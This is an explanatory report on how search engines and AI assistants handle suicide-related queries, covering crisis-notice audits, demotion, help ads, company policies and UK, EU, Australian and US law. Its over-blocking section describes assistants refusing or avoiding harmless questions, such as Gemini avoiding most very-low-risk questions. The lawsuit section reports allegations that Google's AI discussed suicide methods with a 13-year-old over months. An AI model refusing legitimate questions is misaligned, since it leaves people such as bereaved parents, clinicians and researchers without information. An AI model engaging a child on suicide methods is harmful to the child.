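Google's *Helping you find emergency information when you need it* (2010) describes special results for suicide and other emergencies, which the company was then introducing in 13 countries. The communication researchers Florian Arendt, Mario Haim and Sebastian Scherr have since run several tests of when Google shows the suicide notice. They use virtual agents, which are programs that open a browser, type a query as a person would, and record what Google shows.

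In their first test, *Abyss or Shelter?*, Haim, Arendt and Scherr ran about 23,000 searches on Google's German site in February 2015. The notice appeared after 11% of searches for help with suicidal thoughts and after 25% to 31% of searches that suggested an interest in methods. Each agent saw the notice either every time or never, and the researchers could not work out why. The agents' search histories made almost no difference to the ordinary results, so Google did not seem at that time to steer people who had searched for methods towards more content about them.

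How often the notice appeared depended heavily on language. *Equal access to online information?* (Scherr, Haim and Arendt, 2019) compared 11 countries using 2017 data. After searches that suggested an interest in suicide methods, the notice appeared 92% of the time in the United States and the United Kingdom, compared with 36% in Japan and 22% in Germany.

The team repeated the test in March and April 2021 with 1.6 million searches in 17 countries (Scherr, Arendt and Haim, in *Algorithms without frontiers?*). Germany had nearly caught up. In the United States, the notice now appeared after every method-related search in English and 94% of those in Spanish. It appeared after 68% of searches for help in English and 25% of those in Spanish. In India, it appeared after 13% of method-related searches in Hindi and none in Telugu. It never appeared in the test in Sweden, South Africa or Bahrain.

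The figures for help-seeking searches are less certain outside the United States. In other English-speaking countries, the notice appeared after about 68% of these searches in the first week of the 2021 test, but after only about 37% three weeks later. The article describes the set-up as the same both times and does not explain the difference.

The choice of queries also affects how often a notice appears. In the same month, Borge and colleagues saw a notice on only 55% of their Google searches, but half of their queries were in Spanish and most named a particular method.

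A suicide-prevention notice can also disappear when someone adds a celebrity's name to the query. In April 2019, Arendt, Haim and Scherr used software agents to run Google searches from four countries with German-speaking populations (*Investigating Google's suicide-prevention efforts in celebrity suicides using agent-based testing*). The agents searched for seven well-known people who had died by suicide. None of the 55,307 searches produced a notice, even when the query also contained the German word for suicide. Searching for that word alone produced a notice about half the time in Germany and Switzerland. Arendt and colleagues conclude that Google was probably matching queries against a fixed list of keywords.

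Google has since adopted an AI model to recognise more searches by people in crisis, so the 2019 result may no longer hold. That result is still relevant to searches for a name alone, such as the one that produced the AI Overview of a death in July 2026.

### Whether notices change what people do

The earliest evidence comes from a 2010 Google post, cited by Scherr and colleagues, in which the US national helpline reported 9% more legitimate calls after the notice appeared. Calls are the outcome the notice is meant to produce, but the post did not give the period and there was no comparison group, so other causes could have contributed.

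Cheng and Yom-Tov instead studied how people used the search engines. They analysed ten months of Bing searches from 2016 and 2017 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and a smaller set of browser records covering both Bing and Google. They found no association between notices and later suicide-related searches, and concluded that any benefit to search behaviour must be small.

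The study's result combines several comparisons, some much weaker than others. Among people who saw a notice on Bing, 38.6% of those who clicked it later searched about suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click (P = .42). The abstract reports this P value as the effect of displaying the notice, but it compares people who clicked with people who did not. People who clicked were somewhat less likely to open other links on the page (83.7%, compared with 91.5%). People chose whether to click, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

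The Bing data can't separate the effect of displaying a notice from the effect of the region. Bing showed notices in the United States and the United Kingdom but not in Hong Kong or Taiwan, and the researchers had picked the English queries because they triggered notices. A notice therefore appeared for almost every search in the first two regions and for none in the other two. The estimated effect of the notice was 9.3 with a standard error of 34, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

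Comparing the two engines within one place avoids this problem. Google showed notices in Hong Kong and Taiwan and Bing did not. In Hong Kong, 75% of Google users and 70% of Bing users searched about suicide again, but the published percentages match groups of only 28 and 23 people. In Taiwan, the figures were 76% and 80%, and the reported P value implies that Google's users could have been anywhere from about 13 percentage points less likely to 4 points more likely to search again than Bing's. The study therefore didn't find an effect, but it could easily have missed one.

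Later searches are also hard to interpret as an outcome. Someone may phone the helpline in the notice without clicking anything, and the data don't record the call. Someone who stops searching may have found support, lost interest or come to harm. Cheng and Yom-Tov acknowledge both problems and recommend that search engines keep the notices. Their data show no sign that the notices do harm, but that finding is just as imprecise.

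### Moving pages up and down

Demotion lowers a harmful page for everyone whose query matches it, so the engine does not need to recognise that a person is in crisis. Borge and colleagues argue that demoting or removing harmful pages would probably do more good than posting a helpline number, because the dangers of suicide-related content are well documented and the benefits of online prevention messages are not. They did not test this, and no trial has compared the two measures. The best evidence for demotion is still the difference between engines given the same queries.

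Google's published rules give it limited grounds to go further. Google says it may demote a site after finding many policy violations on it. But its self-harm rule for search features exempts ordinary web results, so a pro-suicide page in those results does not seem to count as a violation.

Some direct evidence supports ranking prevention pages higher. In Cheng and Yom-Tov's study, the share of prevention pages among the results shown was the only factor associated with later searches for prevention information. The hazard ratio of 1.18 (P = .002) means that these searches occurred at an 18% higher rate over the next seven days. This seems to compare results made up entirely of prevention pages with results that had none, so a realistic improvement in ranking would have a smaller effect. People who saw more prevention pages may also have already been more interested in help, although the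 researchers adjusted for some of the words in the query.

People who are shown prevention pages may not read them. In every region except the United Kingdom, pro-suicide pages and pages with mixed messages got more than their share of clicks. Prevention pages got only slightly more than their share in most regions, and less in Taiwan. But after adjustment for rank and other factors, people were about equally likely to click on pro-suicide and prevention pages, and more likely to click on neutral ones. This suggests that prevention organisations could gain readers with pages that answer factual questions plainly and then offer support.

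### Advertisements that offer help

A charity can buy an advertisement that appears when someone searches for words the charity has chosen. Unlike with Google's notice, the charity controls the wording and the linked page. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, a randomised trial, reports that many people responded to such an advertisement even though a hotline banner was probably on the same page. Many then called the national hotline from the linked site.

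Whether the advertisement should mention suicide depends on who is searching. *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement With a Suicide Prevention* (Onie, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) compared matched advertisements with and without explicit wording across Australia. People with experience of suicidal thoughts helped to write them. Some had warned that the word "suicide" could alienate people who did not think of themselves as suicidal, while others thought that clear wording would reduce stigma.

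Both groups were partly right, as the share of people who clicked shows:

| What the person searched for | Without explicit wording | With explicit wording |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, with no mention of suicide | 5.11% | 2.77% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 3.50% | 4.93% |
| Help with suicidal thoughts | 6.33% | 8.85% |

The difference for searches about suicidal thoughts narrowly missed statistical significance (P = .052), while the other two were clear. (One paragraph of the article swaps the last two rows. Its later comparisons confirm the order given here.)

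The researchers also counted useful actions on the linked site, such as opening the list of support services, tapping a link to call one, or spending more than two minutes on the site. For searches about suicidal thoughts, explicit wording raised these actions from 110 to 213 per 10,000 times the advertisement appeared. For searches about distress, it lowered them from 112 to 59. These figures don't show how many people contacted a service.

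The two versions ran about five months apart, in March and August 2022, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random, so a change in the season or the news could have affected the results. But a general change would probably have moved all three groups in the same direction, whereas explicit wording helped two groups and hurt the third.

The trial hardly reached people searching for specific means of suicide, whose search results are the worst. Onie and colleagues had prepared a fourth list of keywords for these searches, but it accounted for only 11 of the 153,768 times an advertisement appeared. They could not see how many people had made such searches, so it is unclear why the number was so low. The trial also covered only adults.

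### What carries over to an assistant

A search engine's notice appears on its results page, not on the pages an assistant retrieves, so the company that runs the assistant has to add its own. Microsoft's Copilot was connected to Bing when Van Meter and colleagues tested it in 2024, but only 7 of its 30 answers included a crisis number. Across all five tools tested, 24% of answers included one.

Common Sense Media tested how well Google had done this in its own AI features between May 19 and July 1, 2026, using accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. For each feature, it identified 214 mental health prompts that clearly called for a hotline or a medical referral. AI Overviews gave the appropriate resource for 58% of them and AI Mode for 77%. AI Mode gave a referral for 96% of prompts about suicidal thoughts. AI Overviews responded appropriately to 71% of explicit statements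 and roughly half of indirect ones.

Google disputes the findings. A spokesperson told Axios that the test used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" and that the company could not reproduce the results (Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026)). Google also told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the prompts. Common Sense Media receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, both connected to Google's competitors, but says its funders have no part in testing or scoring. The gap between Google's two features is harder to dismiss than the absolute figures, because the same testers judged both. Google may therefore be able to improve AI Overviews with technology it already has.

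Withholding an AI answer can also leave a person worse off. Google designed AI Mode to show links and existing search features instead of an AI answer for some queries that suggest self-harm. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, an indirect expression of suicidal thoughts produced only a list of links, with no crisis contact. Some of the links led to forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts. The safety of this approach therefore depends on which results appear and whether a crisis notice accompanies them.

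Demoting harmful pages in search results only partly protects people who use assistants. Moving a page from third place to fortieth hides it from most people who search, but an assistant may read that far down or find the page near the top of the results for another of its queries. To restore the protection, the assistant's developer would have to run its own quality or safety check on the pages the assistant retrieves.

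Delisting is more reliable within one search engine, because an assistant that relies on that engine's results can't retrieve a page missing from them. But an assistant may use a different index, or several. If Google delisted a forum in the United Kingdom, for example, Bing could still return it, and so could an assistant that searched through Bing.

Better ranking for prevention pages probably carries over best to assistants, at least on Google, whose AI features use the same core ranking systems as its links. Fewer people may then visit the charities' own sites, though. Advertisements carry over only if the assistant shows ads. If it doesn't, a charity that wants to reach the same people would have to persuade the provider to include its service among the assistant's referrals.

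### What the companies publish

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six AI developers as of February 2026. Most agreed on offering crisis resources but differed on whether the model should continue the conversation. OpenAI described responding with empathy, directing people to professional care and offering exercises to help them calm down. Google's policy for its Gemini chatbot was to redirect people to crisis resources rather than continue the conversation when it classified a prompt as likely to involve suicide or self-harm.

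In April 2026, Google changed Gemini's crisis response to show a panel through which people can call, text or chat with a hotline. The panel stays visible for the rest of the conversation (Health Tech World's *Google quietly updates Gemini’s crisis response as lawsuits mount* (2026)), which implies that people can now keep chatting with Gemini while the panel is displayed.

The comparison by Saltz and Leibowicz covers conversations but not web search. It also leaves out Microsoft and Perplexity, whose main product is an AI search engine. The table shows the crisis policies alongside the companies' documents on search.

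| Company | When a person may be in crisis | Which web sources the AI can use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A classifier for suicide and self-harm triggers a crisis banner in Claude | Developers can limit searches to approved sites or exclude particular ones |
| Google | Gemini shows a crisis panel, and AI Mode may show links and existing search features instead of an answer | Search features may not show content that could directly facilitate self-harm |
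| Microsoft | Bing shows helpline notices and may withhold an AI answer | Bing treats pages that promote suicide methods as low-authority |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT responds with empathy, calming exercises and crisis lines | ChatGPT ranks results by several factors meant to find reliable information |

The rules in the right-hand column do not specify whether an answer may link to a page that would be unsafe to quote. Most of the harmful content in Copilot's answers was in such links, which a crisis banner would not have removed. Anthropic's controls could exclude known pro-suicide sites, but each developer has to choose to use the controls and keep the list of excluded sites up to date. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbids content that facilitates self-harm, but it applies to users and does not govern which pages Google's systems retrieve.

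A referral also leaves the person to contact the service themselves. Saltz and Leibowicz know of no company that connects a person at risk of suicide directly to human support. They cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a personal introduction to a service worked significantly better than an electronic referral.

### The costs of blocking too much

Any system that tries to recognise dangerous questions will also flag harmless ones, and it can easily flag more harmless questions than dangerous ones. Suppose people ask an assistant 10,000 questions about suicide, and 500 of them would be dangerous to answer. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous questions and flags 10% of the rest will flag 450 correctly and 950 by mistake.

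The harm from those 950 mistakes depends on how the assistant responds. If it adds a crisis number to its answer, 950 people see a number they did not need. Scherr and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, and Common Sense Media likewise argues that a service should aim for "vigilance, not precision" when it offers crisis resources. That argument does not extend to refusals, because if the assistant declines to answer, 950 people lose information that could have been useful or even protective.

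Some of them will be looking for help. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a conversation in a crisis may cause harm because it effectively abandons the person. Tone also matters. In Van Meter and colleagues' test, 28 of the 60 answers from the two public versions of ChatGPT came with a notice that the query might violate the tool's policies. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts could easily read that as a reprimand.

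Filters that remove whole categories of site can also remove support that people value. Bojanić and colleagues cite research in which suicidal people liked online help because it was immediate, informal and anonymous. Those people often found formal alternatives impersonal and sometimes came away feeling hopeless. An assistant that excluded every forum and sent everyone to official sites would remove peer support along with encouragement of suicide. Even some of the harmful pages in the 2021 audit carried support information.

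Other people have ordinary reasons to ask about suicide. A bereaved parent may want to understand an inquest, a clinician may need to know what a patient has been reading, and researchers and journalists have to check statistics and examine harmful sites to report on them. Strict filters can keep even safe information from these people. In McBain's test, Gemini avoided answering most of the very-low-risk questions.

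One reply is that a service can withhold method information and still discuss suicide. It can explain to the bereaved parent how an inquest works, and give the journalist the statistics, without describing a method. A second reply is that withholding too much is a less serious mistake than withholding too little. A researcher who doesn't get an answer can usually go to a library, a colleague or the original source, but the harm to a person at risk may be irreversible.

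Both replies support narrow limits on method information and encouragement of suicide, but not refusing everything that mentions suicide, because a person in crisis who is refused may not seek help elsewhere.

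## What does the law require of search engines and assistants?

Google and Microsoft chose most of their safeguards themselves, but in the United Kingdom they also have legal duties. The *Online Safety Act 2023* covers search services and "user-to-user" services, such as forums and social media, where people see what others post. Ofcom enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Woodhouse, 2026), the duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025 and the whole Act should be in force by mid-2027.

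### What search services must do about illegal content

Intentionally encouraging or assisting another person's suicide or attempted suicide is a crime in the UK. The Online Safety Act classes material that does this as priority illegal content. A search company must run systems "designed to minimise the risk of individuals encountering" such material, even if no one has reported it. For other illegal content, the duty starts only when the company knows about it.

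Illegal content is a much narrower category than what the audits counted as harmful. A page that describes methods neutrally is often legal, because its author did not intend to encourage or help anyone. The audit that Ofcom commissioned also counted pages that romanticised suicide, so its 12% figure is not an estimate of the share of links that were illegal.

The duty also covers only content within one click of the results page. Part 3 of the Act, *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, defines search content as what a person may encounter in the results or by interacting with them, for example by clicking. It excludes anything the person reaches through further steps on another site. If a search result leads to a forum's front page and an illegal post is one link further on, the forum is responsible for that post but, on this wording, the search company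 is not. If the result links directly to the post, both are responsible.

Advertisements and the websites of recognised news publishers are exempt. A newspaper article containing method information is therefore not search content, and neither is a full copy of it. An AI summary that rewords the article doesn't clearly fit the exemption. Even so, the AI Overview of a death in July 2026 was probably legal for adults to see, because a neutral account of how someone died does not intentionally encourage suicide.

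A search company has to minimise the risk but does not have to remove every illegal page, whereas a forum has to take illegal content down swiftly once it knows about it. The search company's measures must be proportionate to its size and capacity and to the findings of its own risk assessment, and it also has duties about freedom of expression. Parliament has since set a stricter rule for search services on intimate images shared without consent. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains that when someone reports such an image, a search service must make sure within 48 hours that people can no longer encounter it. Parliament set no such deadline for suicide content.

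In *Protecting people from online suicide and self-harm material* (2025), Ofcom says a search service should take "appropriate moderation action" when it becomes aware of illegal suicide material, which could mean ranking the material lower or keeping it out of the results. The service should also show crisis information when people search for suicide methods or for suicide in general. Google had already introduced helpline notices voluntarily in 2010. Ofcom's recommendations are in codes of practice, and a company that follows them meets its duties, but it can also use other measures that achieve the same thing.

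### Separate duties towards children

The law also protects children from some material that is legal for adults. Since July 25, 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to protect them from content that promotes, encourages or gives instructions for suicide or self-harm. Information about methods can count even if whoever wrote it meant no harm. Ofcom recommends that search services rank this material lower, exclude it from children's results through safe-search settings, and show children crisis information when they search for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

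A search company can apply these settings only if it knows or assumes that the person is a child. Many people search without signing in, and a child who does so may get the same results as an adult.

It is too early to say whether the duties work, but the first results are disappointing. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, told witnesses in November 2026 that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties began (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). Her remark was about all kinds of harmful content and online services in general, so it doesn't show whether search results about suicide changed. On November 16, Ofcom sent the government draft amendments to its codes for illegal content and for children (DCMS, *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children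 Codes of Practice*, 2026).

### The forum that Ofcom investigated first

Ofcom opened its first investigation of a service under the Act on April 9, 2025, about three weeks after the duties on illegal content took effect. The service, which Ofcom has never named, was an online suicide forum whose provider is based in the United States. The case log, *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025), shows how long the case took from the first concerns to a penalty.

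On July 1, 2025, the forum blocked visitors from the UK. Ofcom accepts such a block as an alternative to making a site safe, so it monitored the block and considered whether continuing its investigation would achieve anything more. In early November, the charity Samaritans gave Ofcom evidence that people in the UK could still reach the forum. Ofcom verified this and made the investigation a priority. In January 2026, it told the forum's provider it was working towards a provisional decision.

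In its final decision on May 13, 2026, Ofcom fined the forum's provider £950,000. It found that the provider had not properly assessed the risk of illegal content, had not taken proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it, and had no adequate system for reports and complaints. Illegal material was on the forum throughout the investigation, and the provider had pinned or reposted some of it. Ofcom called the breaches "serious and deliberate", according to *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026). It gave the provider until May 28 to comply and began preparing a court application to have the site blocked.

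That application never reached a court. The forum tightened its block, and on July 20 Ofcom (2026) announced that the vast majority of people in the UK could no longer open the site and that the regulator had no legal routes left. A court can order internet providers to block a site only if the site is still breaking the law, however dangerous it is, so the tighter block removed the grounds for an order. Ofcom considered asking for an order that would take effect if the forum reopened to the UK, but the Act doesn't provide for one. The provider had not paid its fine by the June 12 deadline, but an unpaid fine is not enough for a blocking order either.

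Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* that campaigners condemned the decision. Their objection is reasonable because the forum's own block had already failed once and the provider can lift it at any time. Ofcom says it can regulate a site only as it affects people in the UK, and that any further change would affect users everywhere. It says it will act quickly if the block fails again. It is also working with the government on whether to strengthen its powers, and has told internet providers that they may include suicide material in their content filters.

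Three published counts of deaths linked to the forum all come from the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity for young people. Ofcom's statement gives the figure as "over 130" in the UK, Computer Weekly reported at least 133, and after the fine the foundation gave at least 164 in *Ofcom fines online suicide forum £950,000*. The counts probably differ because the charity made them at different times. Several coroners have cited the forum in reports on individual deaths. A link to the forum does not establish that the person would otherwise have survived, but the forum's part in other deaths may have gone unnoticed.

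### Should Google have listed the site?

The Molly Rose Foundation also complained that Google still listed the forum. Google's reply concerned navigational queries, in which someone searches for a site by name. Demoting the site achieves little for these searches, so Google has to either show it or withhold it.

There is a case for showing the site. The person searching has already heard of it, and some of the people who type its name are parents, clinicians, journalists or researchers. Some of a forum's posts are also legal, and the one-click limit makes it uncertain whether a link to the front page leads to illegal content under the Act. If search engines remove whole sites because parts of them are illegal, they need a rule for how much illegal content justifies removal. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, argues more generally that companies and users should be able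 to predict what the Act requires of them, and lists the over-removal of users' posts among critics' complaints.

The case for delisting is stronger for this forum. People can know its name without having visited it or looked for such a site, as many probably did after the US news story in 2021. Delisting makes the forum harder to reach for someone who has only heard its name, possibly at a moment when that person would turn to something else. It does little harm to other people, because a journalist or a worried parent can learn what they need to know about the forum from reports on it. After May 2026 it was also clear that the site contained illegal material, because Ofcom had consistently found it there, including instructions.

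Under Ofcom's published interpretation of the duty, a search service can either rank content lower or remove it, so a company could argue that ranking it lower is enough. But the duty is to minimise the risk that users encounter the content, and lower ranking barely reduces that risk when someone is searching for a specific site. On that reasoning, only removal would work for those searches.

In its July statement, Ofcom reported that major search engines had removed links to the forum following its investigation, so no court or regulator had to decide whether the law required them to. Ofcom did not name the companies or announce any finding against them. It listed the removal among additional steps to protect people, separate from its enforcement action against the forum. The case shows that search engines can delist a pro-suicide site when a regulator has found illegal content on it, but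 it does not establish that they must, or what they should do about a site that no regulator has investigated. Delisting one forum also leaves the other results unchanged for people looking for method information, most of whom have no particular site in mind.

### When an AI assistant counts as a search service

The Act does not mention AI assistants by name, so whether it covers them depends on what they do. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* explains that the Act defines a search engine as a service or function that lets people search more than one website or database. In November 2024 Ofcom told companies in a letter that the Act may therefore cover chatbots and search assistants (Inside Global Tech's *Ofcom explains how the UK Online Safety Act will apply* (2025)). According to DataGuidance, the letter covered AI tools that modify or add to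 the results of an existing search engine, and standalone tools that give "live" results from the internet.

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it can't generate pornography.

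| Product | Position under the Act in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI summary or chat feature in a search engine | Covered as part of a search service |
| Standalone assistant that searches several websites | Covered as a search service |
| Chatbot built into a social media platform | Covered as part of a user-to-user service |
| Chatbot that meets all three of Ofcom's conditions | Not covered, but ministers can now extend the Act to it |

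Most general-purpose assistants thus fall under the Act because they search the web. A company that adds web search to a chatbot takes on new duties towards both children and adults. This affects many people, since eight in ten UK children and two-thirds of adults now use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

The definitions fit a list of links better than an AI's answer. The law defines search results as content that a search engine presents in response to a search request. If an assistant fetches a page and quotes it, the quotation seems to count as a search result, and a page linked below the answer is within the one-click limit. An assistant may even bring in material that an ordinary search would leave outside the limit, by following links through a site and quoting a page that a person would have needed several clicks to reach.

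But assistants often answer without searching. An answer written entirely from a model's training is hard to call a search result, even though the product as a whole may still be a search service. Users see the same chat window either way, so they can't easily tell which answers the duty covers. The criminal offence also depends on intention, which is easier to establish for someone who wrote a forum post than for a sentence that a model composed. Ofcom doesn't appear to have published a decision that resolves either problem for suicide content.

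### What changed in 2026

The UK government decided to regulate chatbots outside the Act mainly because of sexual images, not suicide. Ofcom had begun investigating a platform whose AI tool people had used to create such images, and on February 16, 2026, the government announced that it would bring chatbot providers under the illegal content duties (Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026)). The law firm Lewis Silkin describes standalone chatbots in general as outside the Act at that time, but Ofcom already treats those that search the web as covered.

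The government gave itself a power to make rules later instead of writing them into the law now. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, criticised this in March in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). She said the amendment did not define a chatbot, left any action to the minister's discretion and did not address harms to children. The last point matters for suicide because the children's duties cover instructions that may be legal for adults, while the new power concerns illegal content. A chatbot that never searches could therefore give a child information about suicide methods without breaching either set of duties.

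In April, the minister Sarah Jones told MPs that the power would allow the government to cover "unregulated AI chatbots" (Parallel Parliament). MPs rejected a proposal to make developers of harmful chatbots criminally liable, according to Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026). The bill became law as the Crime and Policing Act on April 29. That day, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) described chatbots as "set to be" brought into scope.

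The new power lets ministers extend the duties to "AI services", which can include any internet service that can produce AI-generated content. They can use it against illegal AI-generated content and against the use of AI to commit priority offences, which include encouraging or assisting suicide. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, notes that this only lays the groundwork, and in November 2026 Smith still described the extension as a plan. A second law passed on the same day allows the government to restrict children's access to particular online services. The government's consultation on such restrictions covered minimum ages and time limits for AI chatbots.

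### Does delisting reach assistants?

One search engine's decision to remove a site does not oblige other companies to remove it. Each company has its own duty, so an assistant that counts as a search service must minimise the risk of people encountering illegal suicide content even if its search supplier still lists the page. The supplier's decision is not a complete defence, although using an engine that has removed the site would be one sensible way to comply.

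When a search engine delists a site, the change reaches only the AI assistants that get their results from that engine. Ofcom's July statement mentions search engines but not AI assistants, and nobody has published a check of whether assistants still link to the forum. Delisting also doesn't affect copies of the same material on other sites.

An assistant that falls outside UK law has no duty under the Act. For assistants that are covered, the Act applies only to the service as people in the UK use it, so a company may exclude a site from answers in the UK but keep it in answers elsewhere.

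### The European Union and Australia

The EU's Digital Services Act is less specific. It requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google and Bing, to assess the systemic risks of their services and take reasonable measures to reduce them. These risks include illegal content, harm to minors and serious harm to people's physical or mental wellbeing, so legal material about suicide can count. Because of this law, Google publishes a systemic risk report and Bing publishes a transparency report, and both describe how the search engines treat self-harm queries.

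EU law has no general rule requiring search engines to delist pro-suicide sites, and each member state decides whether encouraging suicide is a crime. In June 2026, the Irish politician Sinéad Gibney called on the media minister to ban a website linked to the deaths of two Irish people (Conlon, 2026, *Website encouraging suicide must be banned immediately, says Gibney*).

Australia has gone further in writing rules specifically for search. Industry bodies draft the codes and the regulator, eSafety, registers them, which makes them enforceable. A search code that took effect in December 2025 requires search engines to direct people who search for suicide or self-harm to crisis support, and to check the ages of account holders. In 2023, eSafety refused to register an earlier search code until its drafters extended it to cover AI features, which avoided a later dispute over whether AI answers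 inside a search engine count as search results.

### US law and the suit against Google

The United States has no federal duty like the UK's. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects online services from liability for information that other people provide, including ordinary search results. Whether it protects AI-written text is unsettled. A company could argue that an answer quoting a web page passes on someone else's words, but this argument is weaker for advice the model composed. Web retrieval could therefore bring an assistant under regulation in the UK but give its provider a possible defence in the US.

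New York and California require operators of AI companions to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both laws target systems that simulate a personal relationship, so it is uncertain how far they apply to assistants that people use mainly to look things up. Neither law requires operators to exclude any website.

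Most legal pressure in the US comes from lawsuits by families. On November 2, 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina filed a complaint against Google in a California court. They allege that she spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with Google's AI on a school laptop, in thousands of messages, many about anxiety, depression and suicide methods (Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026), a Bloomberg report). Her parents intervened in March after the school's monitoring software raised an alarm.

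The case concerns a search engine because the school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT on its laptops but not Google Search, which contains AI tools, according to *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express. The family's lawyer, Andrew Liddell, argues that schools should turn off Google Search until Google removes AI Mode or makes it safe for every student. Google told AFP that it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously, and it maintains that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm. No court has ruled on the allegations.

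In its report on the suit, AFP describes a long exchange between a child and an AI, and mentions no web page that the AI found, quoted or linked to. The alleged failure is closer to what the chatbot tests measured, such as whether a model keeps steering a person towards help, than to what search audits measure. If the allegations are true, removing every pro-suicide site from Google's index might not have changed what happened.

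OpenAI faces several wrongful-death suits, including one from the parents of a 16-year-old who allege that he acted on information from ChatGPT. Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits by families of teenagers. A settlement leaves no ruling on what the companies owed their users. So far, neither these suits nor Ofcom's forum case has produced a decision on an assistant that led someone to a harmful page.
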